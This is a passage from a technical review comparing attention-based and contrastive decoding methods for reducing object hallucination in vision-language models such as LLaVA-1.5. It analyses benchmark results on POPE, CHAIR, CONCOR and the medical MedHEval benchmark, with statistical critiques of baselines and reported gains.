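The selected patches are also informative. When Gong and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 only the top ten, its accuracy on the random POPE set was 80.2%, compared with 83.8% for the full image. With a single patch, it was 81.5%. Captions based on the ten patches mentioned fewer real objects, but 50.6% contained an invented one, compared with 60.2% for the full image. Subtracting the branch that uses these patches can therefore penalize many correct words.

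SID builds its contrast branch from the least-attended tokens, the opposite of AvisC, and it hurt performance when Huo and colleagues used the most-attended tokens instead. The experiments differ because SID drops tokens partway through the language model, while AvisC blanks them before they enter it. Even so, SID treats heavily attended tokens as the main evidence for an answer, while AvisC treats them as a distraction.

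AvisC's best result in its original paper was for InstructBLIP, whose accuracy on the adversarial POPE set rose from 73.1% to 81.6%. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 84.5% to 87.9% on the random set but only from 77.1% to 77.5% on the adversarial one. The baseline for both models was ordinary sampling. Less random word choice could explain part of the gain, because with α at 2.5, a second run that scored every word equally would have the same effect as sampling at a temperature of about 0.29.

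AvisC's results also depend on how it disables the other tokens. On the random set, LLaVA-1.5 reached 87.9% when Woo and colleagues set those tokens to zero and 88.5% when they replaced them with noise. Masking them gave only 84.8%, almost the same as the baseline. If the gain came from the information in the blind tokens, the three versions should have given similar results.

DAMRO lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an invented object from 12.4% to 6.0%, compared with 7.6% for VCD. The captions were short, so these rates aren't comparable with those for OPERA and PAI. Average POPE accuracy rose from 82.1% to 85.3%, just above VCD's 85.0%. But on the adversarial set, the published precision and recall imply that LLaVA-1.5 reported 17.0% of absent objects as present with DAMRO, up from 14.2% without it. As with VCD, the accuracy gain came from recognizing more of the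 objects that were present.

### ASCD: steering both runs

Attention-steerable contrastive decoding (ASCD) is based on a measurement of how VCD and ICD affect attention. In *ASCD*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5 on 500 photographs and found that both VCD's noise and ICD's misleading instructions moved attention from the image to the text. Stronger disturbances moved it further, though the changes marked in their figure are small, with attention falling by 0.012 for the image and rising by 0.014 for the text. They conclude that steering attention directly would be better.

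The measurement doesn't show that the shift in attention makes VCD or ICD work. A noised image contains less usable information, so attention may move away from it as a side effect. Both methods also brought little improvement in the same paper's tests of LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding. VCD raised the share of captions with an invented object from 53.2% to 56.8%, ICD left it almost unchanged at 52.8%, and both lowered POPE accuracy.

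ASCD first needs a one-time profile of the model, made with about 500 images, to find the heads that most favor text over the image. These heads were nearly the same for other photographs, longer captions and even chest X-rays, but differed from model to model. For each new token, ASCD then does the following:

1. Run the model with stronger attention to the image in the text-heavy heads, using PAI's formula.
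2. Run it again with weaker attention, in all heads, to the few image tokens that currently receive the most. Their scores become s − α_neg|s|, where α_neg sets the size of the reduction.
3. Combine the two sets of logits and apply the plausibility constraint:

$$z_{\text{ASCD}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{raised}}(w) - \alpha\, z_{\text{lowered}}(w)$$

ASCD's formula doesn't include the model's ordinary prediction. Its stated aim is to emphasize the image, but the printed algorithm raises every score in the text-heavy heads, including the scores for text. Like SID, ASCD weakens the most-attended image tokens in the contrast branch, whereas AvisC keeps only those tokens.

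With greedy decoding, ASCD improved both scores for all the models tested, including the newer Qwen2.5-VL:

| Model | Captions with an invented object (%) | POPE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 53.2 → 35.6 | 85.37 → 86.53 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 51.2 → 33.0 | 85.52 → 87.78 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 31.6 → 21.8 | 83.93 → 84.85 |
| Phi2-SigLIP | 29.0 → 21.8 | 87.19 → 87.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.2 → 24.4 | 87.72 → 88.91 |

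ASCD also matched or improved on the ordinary model's scores in five general image question-answering tests. This is better evidence than a low CHAIR score alone, but Wang and colleagues don't report coverage or caption length with their main results, so ASCD's captions could still omit more real objects, as PAI's do.

### Extra runs and stored attention

OPERA, AvisC and DAMRO are decoding rules in the strict sense, because they adjust the scores only after the model has computed its normal prediction. PAI and ASCD change the computation that produces the prediction.

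| Method | What it does with attention | Model runs per token |
|---|---|---|
| OPERA | Reads the weights among generated tokens | Five beams with five candidates each, plus rollbacks |
| PAI | Raises scores for image tokens | One with the image, one without |
| AvisC | Reads the language model's weights on image tokens | Two |
| DAMRO | Reads the image encoder's weights | Two, one with only a few image tokens |
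| ASCD | Raises some scores and lowers others | Two |

Liu and colleagues report that PAI takes almost the same time as ordinary decoding and OPERA takes considerably longer, but they give no timings. ASCD's abstract describes its overhead as negligible, also without timings. ASCD needs two full runs of the model per token, so it should take about as long as VCD.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. A full attention map contains a weight for every pair of positions, in every head of every layer. For a 700-token input to a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, that is about 500 million weights, or 1 gigabyte at two bytes each. An input five times as long needs 25 times as much memory.

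*MEDHEVAL* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of medical hallucinations, did not test OPERA on the 7B or 13B version of LLaVA-NeXT, or AvisC on the 13B version. It omitted them because LLaVA-NeXT represents each image with many more tokens than LLaVA-1.5 does.

OPERA's default settings produced nonsensical chest X-ray reports with LLaVA-Med-1.5, so σ was halved to 25 and the rollback threshold was raised from 15 to 25. Halving σ makes a product of ten weights about a thousand times smaller.

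Chang and colleagues ran two other methods at weaker settings than in the methods' original tests on LLaVA-1.5. They set AvisC's contrast strength to 1 instead of 2.5, and PAI's α to 0.2 instead of 0.5. At 0.2, PAI had not reduced invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions, though a medical model may respond differently.

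## Do the gains on everyday photographs come from the contrast itself?

VCD's gains mostly don't come from its contrast. Two studies replaced the contrast with things that can't detect a hallucination, such as a prompt that encourages "yes", a fixed number or random noise, and the scores usually stayed about the same or improved. A third study measured directly whether the contrast favors true objects over false ones. Its results were better for SID and AvisC, though part of that may have a simpler explanation.

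### More "yes" answers, right and wrong

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, ran VCD and SID on POPE with greedy decoding and found that far more answers changed from "no" to "yes" than the other way. On the random MSCOCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 had answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time, although half the objects asked about were present, so extra "yes" answers helped. VCD raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial questions for GQA, another photograph collection, the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

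The push toward "yes" comes from the contrast branch, because the subtraction favors "yes" when noise makes the model less inclined to say it. With only the noised image, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 28.2% of the random questions. The published figures imply that it recognized 55% of the present objects, down from 76%, and said "yes" to 1.5% of the absent ones, down from 2.1%. So noise mostly hid objects, but VCD needs it to make the model invent them. Noise does have that effect in captions, but apparently not when a question names one object.

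Yin and colleagues tested whether extra "yes" answers alone could explain the gains by building two substitutes with no contrast branch. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other answers "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a threshold τ. If the two probabilities add up to one, this just lowers the probability needed for "yes" from 50% to (1 − τ)/2.

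Call a "yes" to a present object a hit and a "yes" to an absent one a false alarm. Half the objects are present, so both rates follow from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers, in percent:

$$\text{hits} = \text{accuracy} + \text{yes share} - 50 \qquad \text{false alarms} = \text{yes share} - \text{accuracy} + 50$$

The table applies this to LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO. The random and adversarial sets include questions about the same objects present in the images, so one column of hits covers both.

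| Method | Hits (%) | False alarms, random (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | False alarms, adversarial (%) | Accuracy, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 76.3 | 2.1 | 87.1 | 9.0 | 83.6 |
| VCD | 85.0 | 7.8 | 88.6 | 21.2 | 81.9 |
| SID | 80.3 | 4.5 | 87.9 | 15.6 | 82.3 |
| Prompt favoring "yes" | 77.8 | 2.6 | 87.6 | 10.3 | 83.7 |
| Near ties become "yes" | 83.8 | 4.6 | 89.6 | 16.5 | 83.6 |

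Turning near ties into "yes" was more accurate than VCD on both sets. The comparison with SID is more informative because, on the random set, SID and its substitute had almost the same false-alarm rate, but the substitute's hit rate was 3.5 points higher. The substitutes also failed where VCD did. On the adversarial GQA questions, for example, the near-tie rule cut accuracy to 76.4%.

Rebalancing can also work in the other direction, away from "yes". The method in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) has no contrast branch, yet it beat greedy decoding by up to 10.2 points on questions where greedy decoding leaned toward "yes". It also brought the share of "yes" answers closer to balance, which may account for some of the gain.

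Equal scores don't prove equal causes, however. VCD could be correcting individual mistakes and still land near the accuracy of a crude rule.

### The constraint by itself

The second possible source of the gains is the plausibility constraint, which the three methods share. Yin and colleagues give the example of a photograph with no cell phone in it, for which LLaVA-1.5 gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling therefore gets this wrong 8.8% of the time. With β at 0.1, the constraint removes every token below 9.12%, including "yes", so the answer is always right even without the contrast.

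They then sampled with the constraint alone. These are LLaVA-1.5's accuracies on MSCOCO:

| Question set | Sampling | Sampling with the constraint | Sampling with VCD | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.6 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| Popular | 82.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| Adversarial | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 83.6 |

The paper reports a gain of about 2.5% from the constraint, but its tables show 0.9 to 1.9 points, depending on the model and questions. It also says the constraint accounts for nearly all of the improvement from contrastive decoding. This is true for ICD and SID on GQA. For VCD, however, the constraint accounted for an average of 1.4 of the 2.0 points gained on GQA, and for less than half of the gain on the random MSCOCO set, where extra "yes" answers help most.

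At β = 0.1, the constraint moves sampling about halfway to greedy decoding, not all the way as the paper claims. A wrong answer with a probability of 20% survives the filter, and sampling still picks it one time in five.

### Why greedy decoding is the fairer baseline

On a yes/no question, sampling is less accurate than greedy decoding. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 80%, and answers with that probability are right 80% of the time. Greedy decoding is then right 80% of the time, but sampling is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, because it sometimes picks the less likely answer.

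*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) proves a theorem about when greedy decoding is optimal for questions about images, and quotes POPE results for four older models. Greedy decoding beat top-p sampling for all four, with 84.8% against 81.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and 76.8% against 60.6% for MiniGPT-4. These gaps are as large as many published gains, so a method that makes sampling less random can look like a remedy for hallucination.

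Sampling is still useful, for instance when someone wants several different captions. But a developer who reports gains under sampling should also show what a lower temperature achieves. Some now routinely run the comparison with greedy decoding too. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) repeats its tests with greedy decoding to rule out effects of sampling.

### Does the push depend on whether the object is there?

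Bendre and colleagues looked inside the model for selectivity, which matching scores can't reveal. They ran LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding on 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO photographs. For each question, they recorded the shift, which is the lead of "yes" in the normal run minus its lead in the contrast branch. A useful contrast should give a lower shift when the object is absent.

They compared the model's 3,453 right "yes" answers with its roughly 260 wrong ones. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong "yes" gets a stronger push away from "yes" than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

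| Method | AUC | Mean shift, wrong "yes" | Mean shift, right "yes" | Wrong "yes" answers pushed further toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD shifts the scores by a large and nearly equal amount whether the answer is right or wrong. ICD shifts them in the right direction, but so weakly that it could rarely change the answer, since the median lead of "yes" was 3.16.

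A result near 0.5 could also come from an insensitive test, so Bendre and colleagues checked its sensitivity. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's hidden states whether the object was present, then built an artificial shift that made "yes" less likely when the classifier judged the object absent. That shift scored 0.89. For VCD, the test would have detected a selective component of 0.15 logits, which is 1/24 of the average size of VCD's shift.

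The classifier results also suggest why the subtraction fails. The classifier could still partly distinguish present objects from absent ones using the contrast branch alone, with an AUC of 0.78 for VCD, 0.80 for SID and 0.94 for ICD. Evidence about the object that appears in both runs tends to cancel in the subtraction.

I would put less weight on their dismissal of SID.

They call its AUC of 0.691 too weak to be useful, because whether an answer was wrong explained less than 3% of the variation in the shift. But only 7% of the "yes" answers were wrong, which keeps the share explained low for any method. By a rough calculation, whether an answer was wrong would explain only about 16% of the variation even in the artificial shift.

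The comparison also can't show whether a method corrects LLaVA-1.5's most common mistake, denying that an object is present, because it covers only "yes" answers. The model denied 1,047 objects that were present, four times the number it reported that were absent.

### One number for every question

For the next control, Bendre and colleagues replaced each method's shift with a single constant, added to the lead of "yes" on all 9,000 questions. A constant contains no information about any image.

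| Method | Accuracy with its real shifts (%) | Accuracy with its average shift on every question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04 | 86.48 |
| ICD | 85.04 | 84.93 |
| SID | 85.89 | 86.43 |

Greedy decoding scored 85.49%, and the best constant shift, 0.84 logits, reached 86.86%. The researchers appear to have chosen that constant on the same questions they scored, which slightly inflates its result. The averages in the table don't have this problem, because they come from the methods themselves and not from the correct answers. VCD lost 1.4 points by varying its shift between questions instead of applying the same shift to all of them. SID lost half a point, so its selectivity among "yes" answers didn't improve accuracy over the whole test.

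### Captions with noise in place of the contrast

A caption has no "yes" to favor, so Bendre and colleagues used other controls there. They generated captions for 500 MSCOCO photographs with three models, and sampled at a temperature of 1 except in the greedy runs. The table gives the percentage of captions with an invented object:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
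| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |
| Random noise matched to VCD | 51.4 | – | – |

VCD includes the constraint but did worse than the constraint alone on all three models, so the subtraction seems to have cancelled a benefit the constraint would have given. SID did slightly better than the constraint on LLaVA-1.5 and worse on the newer models. The paper's summary of its findings includes ICD, but the table has no row for it.

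For the last row, the researchers kept the constraint but replaced VCD's adjustments with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. The standard deviation was only 0.38 logits. If each word gets its own random number, noise of that size would overturn a one-logit lead only about 3% of the time. This control is therefore close to the constraint alone, and the 2-point difference between them could be due to chance with 500 photographs. The captions were no worse with noise in place of VCD's adjustments, though this doesn't show that the adjustments are themselves noise.

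Yin and colleagues had found the same pattern with greedy decoding. VCD raised the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%, and SID raised it to 24.9%. Neither study reports how many real objects the captions mentioned, so differences in length or coverage could explain some of these gaps.

Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed the layers of only one model on one yes/no test, because the analysis requires storing data from every layer for both runs. They also note that CHAIR has a limited vocabulary.

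### A contest between true and false objects

Chen and colleagues designed their benchmark, CONCOR, to separate the contrast from everything around it. It applies their rule for any two words, in which Δ is the score that a word loses in the contrast branch, to a true object and a false one. The difference between the two losses is the contrastive grounding margin:

$$\text{margin} = \Delta_{\text{true}} - \Delta_{\text{false}}$$

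The contrast helps only if weakening the input lowers the true object's score more than the false object's. The subtraction adds α times the difference between these two drops to the true object's lead.

The main test uses 2,000 MSCOCO photographs, each paired with five options: one object that is in the picture and four that are not. The first false object is the one that most often appears with an object in the picture, the second fits the scene as a whole, the third rarely appears in such scenes, and the fourth is random. For a photograph with a backpack, a book, a cell phone and a knife, the false options were a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink. The model answers each question five times, with the options in different positions, by choosing a letter from A to E. It must get at least three right.

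Chen and colleagues read the margins from the raw scores, before any constraint, and drew the answers by sampling. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B:

| Method | Mean margin | Positive margin (% of questions) | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Accuracy, α = 1 (%) | Accuracy, α = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | – | – | – | – | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6 | 62 | 100 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
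| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6 | 135 | 8 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7 | 288 | 81 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3 | 255 | 15 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

VCD fails the test, while ICD, AvisC and SID pass. A higher α multiplies every margin without changing its sign, so it helps ICD and AvisC, whose margins are nearly always positive. SID makes large corrections but also large mistakes. On the questions where SID turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the true object lost an average of 2.28 logits relative to the winning false one, compared with 0.35 for ICD. Tripling a loss that large overturns more correct answers.

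AvisC and SID also had positive average margins on the larger LLaVA-1.5, on two sizes of InstructBLIP, and on smaller samples from two other photograph collections. ICD was less dependable, cutting accuracy on the smaller InstructBLIP from 47.2% to 41.7% even though it was designed mainly for models of that kind. A positive average margin also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. VCD had an average margin of 0.18 on the larger LLaVA-1.5, but accuracy still fell from 87.2% to 85.1%.

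### What a positive margin can hide

Even a useless contrast branch that gave every option the same score would produce a positive margin whenever the model already preferred the true object. The margin would equal the model's original lead, and the subtraction would only make sampling less random. If the true object leads its only plausible alternative by one logit, ordinary sampling picks it 73% of the time. With the useless contrast branch, this rises to 88% at α = 1 and 98% at α = 3.

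AvisC's results partly fit this account. On the questions it corrected, it raised the true object's logit by 17.4, the strongest false object's by 16.2 and the other false objects' by 14.5. A method that widens the gaps in the model's existing ranking would raise the strongest false object more than the other false ones, which a method that targeted hallucinations shouldn't do. ICD doesn't show this pattern, since it lowered the logits of all the false objects by about 0.1.

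The same question arises on POPE, where Chen and colleagues contrast AvisC with VCD. The last row of this table adds the greedy result of Bendre and colleagues for the same model and the same three MSCOCO question sets:

| Method, LLaVA-1.5 7B | Hits (%) | False alarms (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.4 | 8.1 | 83.1 |
| VCD | 76.6 | 10.4 | 83.1 |
| ICD | 72.9 | 7.0 | 82.9 |
| SID | 78.3 | 8.9 | 84.7 |
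| AvisC | 76.0 | 7.0 | 84.5 |
| Greedy decoding, no contrast | 76.7 | 5.7 | 85.5 |

VCD had more hits and more false alarms, as a general bias toward "yes" would produce. AvisC had more hits and fewer false alarms, which Chen and colleagues interpret as genuine suppression of hallucinations. A bias toward "yes" or "no" couldn't produce that result, but less random sampling could, because it removes accidental misses and false alarms. Greedy decoding, which uses no contrast, had more hits and fewer false alarms than AvisC. The comparison isn't exact, because the two papers may have worded their prompts differently, but it leaves AvisC's advantage unproven until someone repeats the test with a greedy baseline.

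AvisC's success also didn't extend to captions. On AMBER, a benchmark that includes image descriptions, the share of LLaVA-1.5 responses with a hallucination was 46.4% with both ordinary sampling and VCD, 48.0% with AvisC, 40.2% with ICD and 39.0% with SID. Chen and colleagues attribute AvisC's result partly to the text already generated. When ordinary sampling continued an opening generated with AvisC, the hallucination rate in the continuation was 23.3%, compared with 21.3% when the opening also came from ordinary sampling.

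### Where the studies agree

All three studies find that VCD doesn't separate true objects from false ones. They seem to disagree about SID, mainly because they use different standards. Bendre and colleagues count how often a method raises the score of an invented object, and conclude from the high count that there is no useful signal. But raising every word's score by the same amount has no effect. A method helps if it raises the scores of real objects more than those of invented ones, which is the condition behind the grounding margin.

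Their own data look better for SID by that standard. Among the ten most likely words at each step of a caption, SID changed the scores of real and invented objects by an average of +0.51 and −0.19 logits on LLaVA-1.5, +0.57 and +0.23 on Qwen2.5-VL, and +1.08 and +0.43 on InternVL3. For VCD, the two averages were within 0.08 logits of each other on every model. These figures pool words from different points in the captions, so they only roughly indicate what happens when two words compete.

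SID's contrast therefore seems to favor real objects on average. But it didn't beat greedy decoding on captions in either critical study, which fits the finding that it also makes many correct answers wrong.

### A small gain that survives

The VCD, ICD and SID teams don't appear to have published a reply to the criticism by Yin and colleagues. Shin's work comes closest, taking up that criticism and testing a contrast branch with no image against greedy decoding. The method Shin tests is the core of M3ID, without the growing weight or confidence threshold.

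On 2,400 adversarial POPE questions, contrasting against a branch with no image raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.58% to 84.50%. False alarms fell from 141 to 125 and missed objects from 253 to 247. Both runs used greedy decoding, so less random sampling can't explain the gain. A constant shift toward "yes" or "no" can't explain it either, because it can't reduce both kinds of error at once. Using a noised image in the contrast branch instead lowered accuracy to 80.71% and raised false alarms to 220.

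This is the clearest sign in these studies that a contrast can add something, but it corrected just 38 answers and made 16 correct ones wrong. The effect also depends on the model. On LLaVA-NeXT, all 69 changed answers went from "no" to "yes", and false alarms rose. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, the contrast shortened the text by 16% but still increased the share of mentioned objects that were invented, from 25.7% to 28.2%. Shin suggests, without testing it, that the caption so far already describes the image, so the branch without the image can also predict correct words, which the subtraction then penalizes.

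### DoLa, M3ID and the other untested methods

None of the three studies tested DoLa or M3ID. Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, at least compared both with greedy decoding while introducing a method of their own. The POPE figures are average accuracies over three photograph collections, and the caption figures are percentages with an invented object:

| Method | POPE, LLaVA-1.5 | POPE, Qwen2.5-VL | POPE, InternVL3 | Captions, LLaVA-1.5 | Captions, Qwen2.5-VL | Captions, InternVL3 |
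|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 79.5 | 84.2 | 89.2 | 53.8 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
| DoLa | 79.6 | 81.4 | 86.6 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 28.8 |
| M3ID | 79.5 | 83.6 | 89.1 | 57.0 | 33.8 | 29.2 |
| VCD | 77.7 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 52.8 | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| SID | 80.4 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 50.6 | 37.6 | 33.0 |

M3ID hardly changed the POPE answers, as expected from its low weight at the first word. DoLa made the newer models less accurate, apparently by making them answer "no" more often. For InternVL3, the precision and F1 scores with DoLa imply that the share of present objects it recognized fell from about 90% to 80%. SID improved two models' POPE scores and lowered the third's by almost four points.

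LLaVA-1.5 leaned toward "yes" in these tests, giving that answer roughly 62% of the time according to the published scores, but leaned toward "no" in most of the tests by Yin and colleagues. A method that adds "yes" answers can therefore look good in one laboratory and bad in another, even when both use the same model.

These score comparisons used no constant or matched noise in place of the contrast, so they can't show why DoLa or M3ID changes an answer. These studies didn't test OPERA, PAI, DAMRO or ASCD with such controls either. Less random sampling can't explain the large caption gains of PAI and ASCD, because their developers measured them against greedy decoding.

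## Which methods helped and which hurt when seven were tested on medical images?

No method helped on every medical task. In March 2025, Chang and colleagues tested VCD, M3ID, DoLa, OPERA, AvisC, DAMRO and PAI on their MedHEval benchmark. OPERA and DoLa made LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical vision-language model, more accurate on questions about chest X-rays, while VCD and M3ID made it less accurate. But DoLa worsened the same model's written reports. Every method lowered the older LLaVA-Med's score on questions that involve a patient's history.

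### Three causes of error

MedHEval groups hallucinations by cause. A model may misread the image, such as by reporting fluid around the lungs when the X-ray shows none. It may lack medical knowledge and so recognize pneumonia but name the wrong treatment. Or it may ignore the patient's history, such as when it attributes a white area to infection even though the notes record that a surgeon removed that part of the lung.

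The images come from SLAKE and VQA-RAD, which contain questions and answers about radiology images, and from IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR, which pair chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the benchmark's 15,976 questions. Some are closed, answered with "yes", "no" or a listed choice, and others are open-ended.

GPT-4 may have written some wrong answers into the key. If a share ε of the yes/no answers is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a gets a measured accuracy of

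$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon + a(1-2\varepsilon)$$

If 5% of the answer key were wrong at random, a real gain of 3 points would appear as 2.7. Such errors shrink the differences between methods but don't reverse them, though systematic errors could.

Chang and colleagues tested the decoding methods on four models. Two are medical models. *LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is the general model LLaVA trained further on biomedical images and text, and LLaVA-Med 1.5, from May 2024, uses Mistral-7B as its language model. The other two are the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-NeXT, a general model.

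Methods that counter the language prior should suit the medical models. These models were trained on figures from research articles, which Li, Wong and colleagues warn may over-represent positive findings and extreme cases. A model trained on such figures might be biased towards reporting disease, even in a normal scan.

Apart from using weaker settings for OPERA, AvisC and PAI, Chang and colleagues didn't tune the methods for medical images. They ran VCD with a contrast strength of 1 and 500 noise steps, settings that *ONLY* (2025), a paper on another decoding method, also uses as the default. A faint shadow on a lung probably disappears under much less noise than a banana in an everyday photo does, so a poor result for VCD may partly reflect the noise level.

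### Closed questions about chest X-rays

The table shows accuracy on 5,587 questions. The last column converts each change into a net number of answers.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-1.5, unmodified | 68.4 | – | – |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5, VCD | 67.2 | −1.2 | −67 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5, M3ID | 66.7 | −1.7 | −95 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5, DoLa | 71.4 | +3.0 | +168 |
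| LLaVA-Med-1.5, OPERA | 74.2 | +5.8 | +324 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B, unmodified | 53.4 | – | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B, DoLa | 48.1 | −5.3 | −296 |

For a single accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.684 \times 0.316}{5587}} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6 points. If the two runs in a comparison used different questions, a difference of less than about 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. But both runs answer the same questions, so the uncertainty depends on how many answers changed. If a method corrects b answers and spoils c, the difference is clear at the usual 95% level when

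$$|b-c| > 1.96\sqrt{b+c}$$

VCD's net loss of 67 correct answers passes this test only if fewer than about 21% of the answers switched between right and wrong. The limit for M3ID is about 42%, so its loss is more likely to be real. The net changes for DoLa and OPERA pass no matter how many answers switched. These calculations treat the questions as independent, and the true margins of error are wider if several questions are about the same X-ray.

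Chang and colleagues tested 25 combinations of method and model, omitting some runs for LLaVA-NeXT. If no method had any effect, about one combination would still show a statistically significant difference at the 95% level by chance. That is a reason to ignore VCD's small loss, but not the gains of DoLa and OPERA.

A decoding method can produce a real gain in accuracy without making the model better at reading X-rays. Suppose that "no" is correct for 70% of yes/no questions, and a model that can't read the images says "yes" at random half the time. Its accuracy is 50%. If a decoding method makes it say "yes" only 40% of the time, still at random, accuracy rises to 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54%. That 4-point gain is larger than DoLa's gain on LLaVA-Med-1.5.

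Such a shift is a plausible explanation for DoLa's results, because DoLa can change how readily a model says "yes", and the same change can help one model and hurt another. Better recall of facts is a less likely explanation, because Da Silva and colleagues found little benefit from DoLa on Mistral-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-Med-1.5. Evaluators would need separate accuracy figures for "yes" and "no" questions to distinguish the two explanations.

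OPERA's gain is the largest and the hardest to explain by its mechanism, because the pattern it penalizes develops over long texts. If LLaVA-Med-1.5 answered in full sentences, the pattern had more text in which to develop. Otherwise, the improvement may come from beam search, on which OPERA is built. The seven methods don't include ordinary beam search, so the benefit of OPERA's own two rules is unknown.

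M3ID's net loss of 95 answers is also larger than expected from its formula, since the correction is close to zero at the first word. Probably the evaluation used an offset, the answers were longer than one word, or M3ID and the unmodified model picked their tokens by different rules.

### Greedy decoding or sampling?

The two medical models come with different decoding rules. The evaluation command that Li, Wong and colleagues published for LLaVA-Med-1.5 sets the temperature to 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. For the original LLaVA-Med, the answering script published with *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) samples at a temperature of 0.7.

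The difference between sampling and greedy decoding could matter more than any method in the table. If a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 80%, and that answer is right in 80% of such cases, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 is right about 73% of the time, compared with 80% for greedy decoding.

If the unmodified models in MedHEval followed these rules, the results for the two medical models need to be interpreted differently. DoLa and OPERA would have beaten a greedy baseline on LLaVA-Med-1.5, so less random sampling couldn't explain their gains. VCD's small loss might come from sampling, which its developers used in their main tests. With the original LLaVA-Med, any method that made the output less random would start with an advantage, so a gain would be weak evidence of reduced hallucination. A loss would be stronger evidence of harm, because it would have occurred despite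 that advantage.

### Fewer invented findings, more omitted ones

To evaluate reports, Chang and colleagues adapted CHAIR to count medical findings instead of everyday objects. Recall matters as much as avoiding hallucinations, because missing a collapsed lung can be as dangerous as reporting a tumor that isn't there.

On LLaVA-Med-1.5, M3ID lowered CHAIR from 19.74% to 18.18%, but also lowered recall from 13.27% to 10.71%. In relative terms, the reports included 19% fewer correct findings, and the share of findings that were invented fell by 8%.

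The cost is easier to see in numbers of findings. If both scores count the same findings across all the reports, then

$$\text{invented} = \text{correct} \times \frac{\text{CHAIR}}{1-\text{CHAIR}}$$

For every 1,000 findings that are really there, this gives:

| | Unmodified | M3ID |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly mentioned | 133 | 107 |
| Omitted | 867 | 893 |
| Invented | 33 | 24 |

M3ID removed about 9 invented findings and 26 correct ones. Deleting the same number of findings at random would have removed about 7 invented and 28 correct ones. Most of M3ID's apparent benefit in reports therefore comes from mentioning fewer findings.

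The table also shows how much larger the problem of omission is. The unmodified model missed about 27 findings for each one it invented.

M3ID probably lost correct findings because, as a report grows, it increasingly penalizes whatever the text alone makes likely. Some findings often occur together, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. Once the report mentions the enlarged heart, the fluid becomes easier to predict from the text, and M3ID may then leave it out even when it is visible. In Favero and colleagues' captions, M3ID likewise left out a man beside a dog on a leash.

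M3ID's 1.6-point improvement in CHAIR and 2.6-point loss in recall are both uncertain because the test used only 490 reports. CHAIR and recall are shares of findings, so their standard errors depend on the number of findings per report. If each report contributed three findings to each score, two independent runs would have to differ by about 2.8 points in CHAIR or 2.3 points in recall to rule out chance at the 95% level. By this standard, the CHAIR improvement is too small to interpret, and the recall loss is just large enough. With one finding per report, the recall threshold would be about 4 points, and the loss would also fall short. Comparing the two versions of each report directly would give narrower margins.

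DoLa worsened both CHAIR and recall on LLaVA-Med-1.5 but improved two scores that measure similarity to the radiologist's report. Such scores can rise without the output becoming more accurate. "There is a pleural effusion" contradicts "There is no pleural effusion" but shares four of its five words. Many sentences in chest X-ray reports are routine statements that something looks normal, so a model can also score higher by imitating the radiologist's style.

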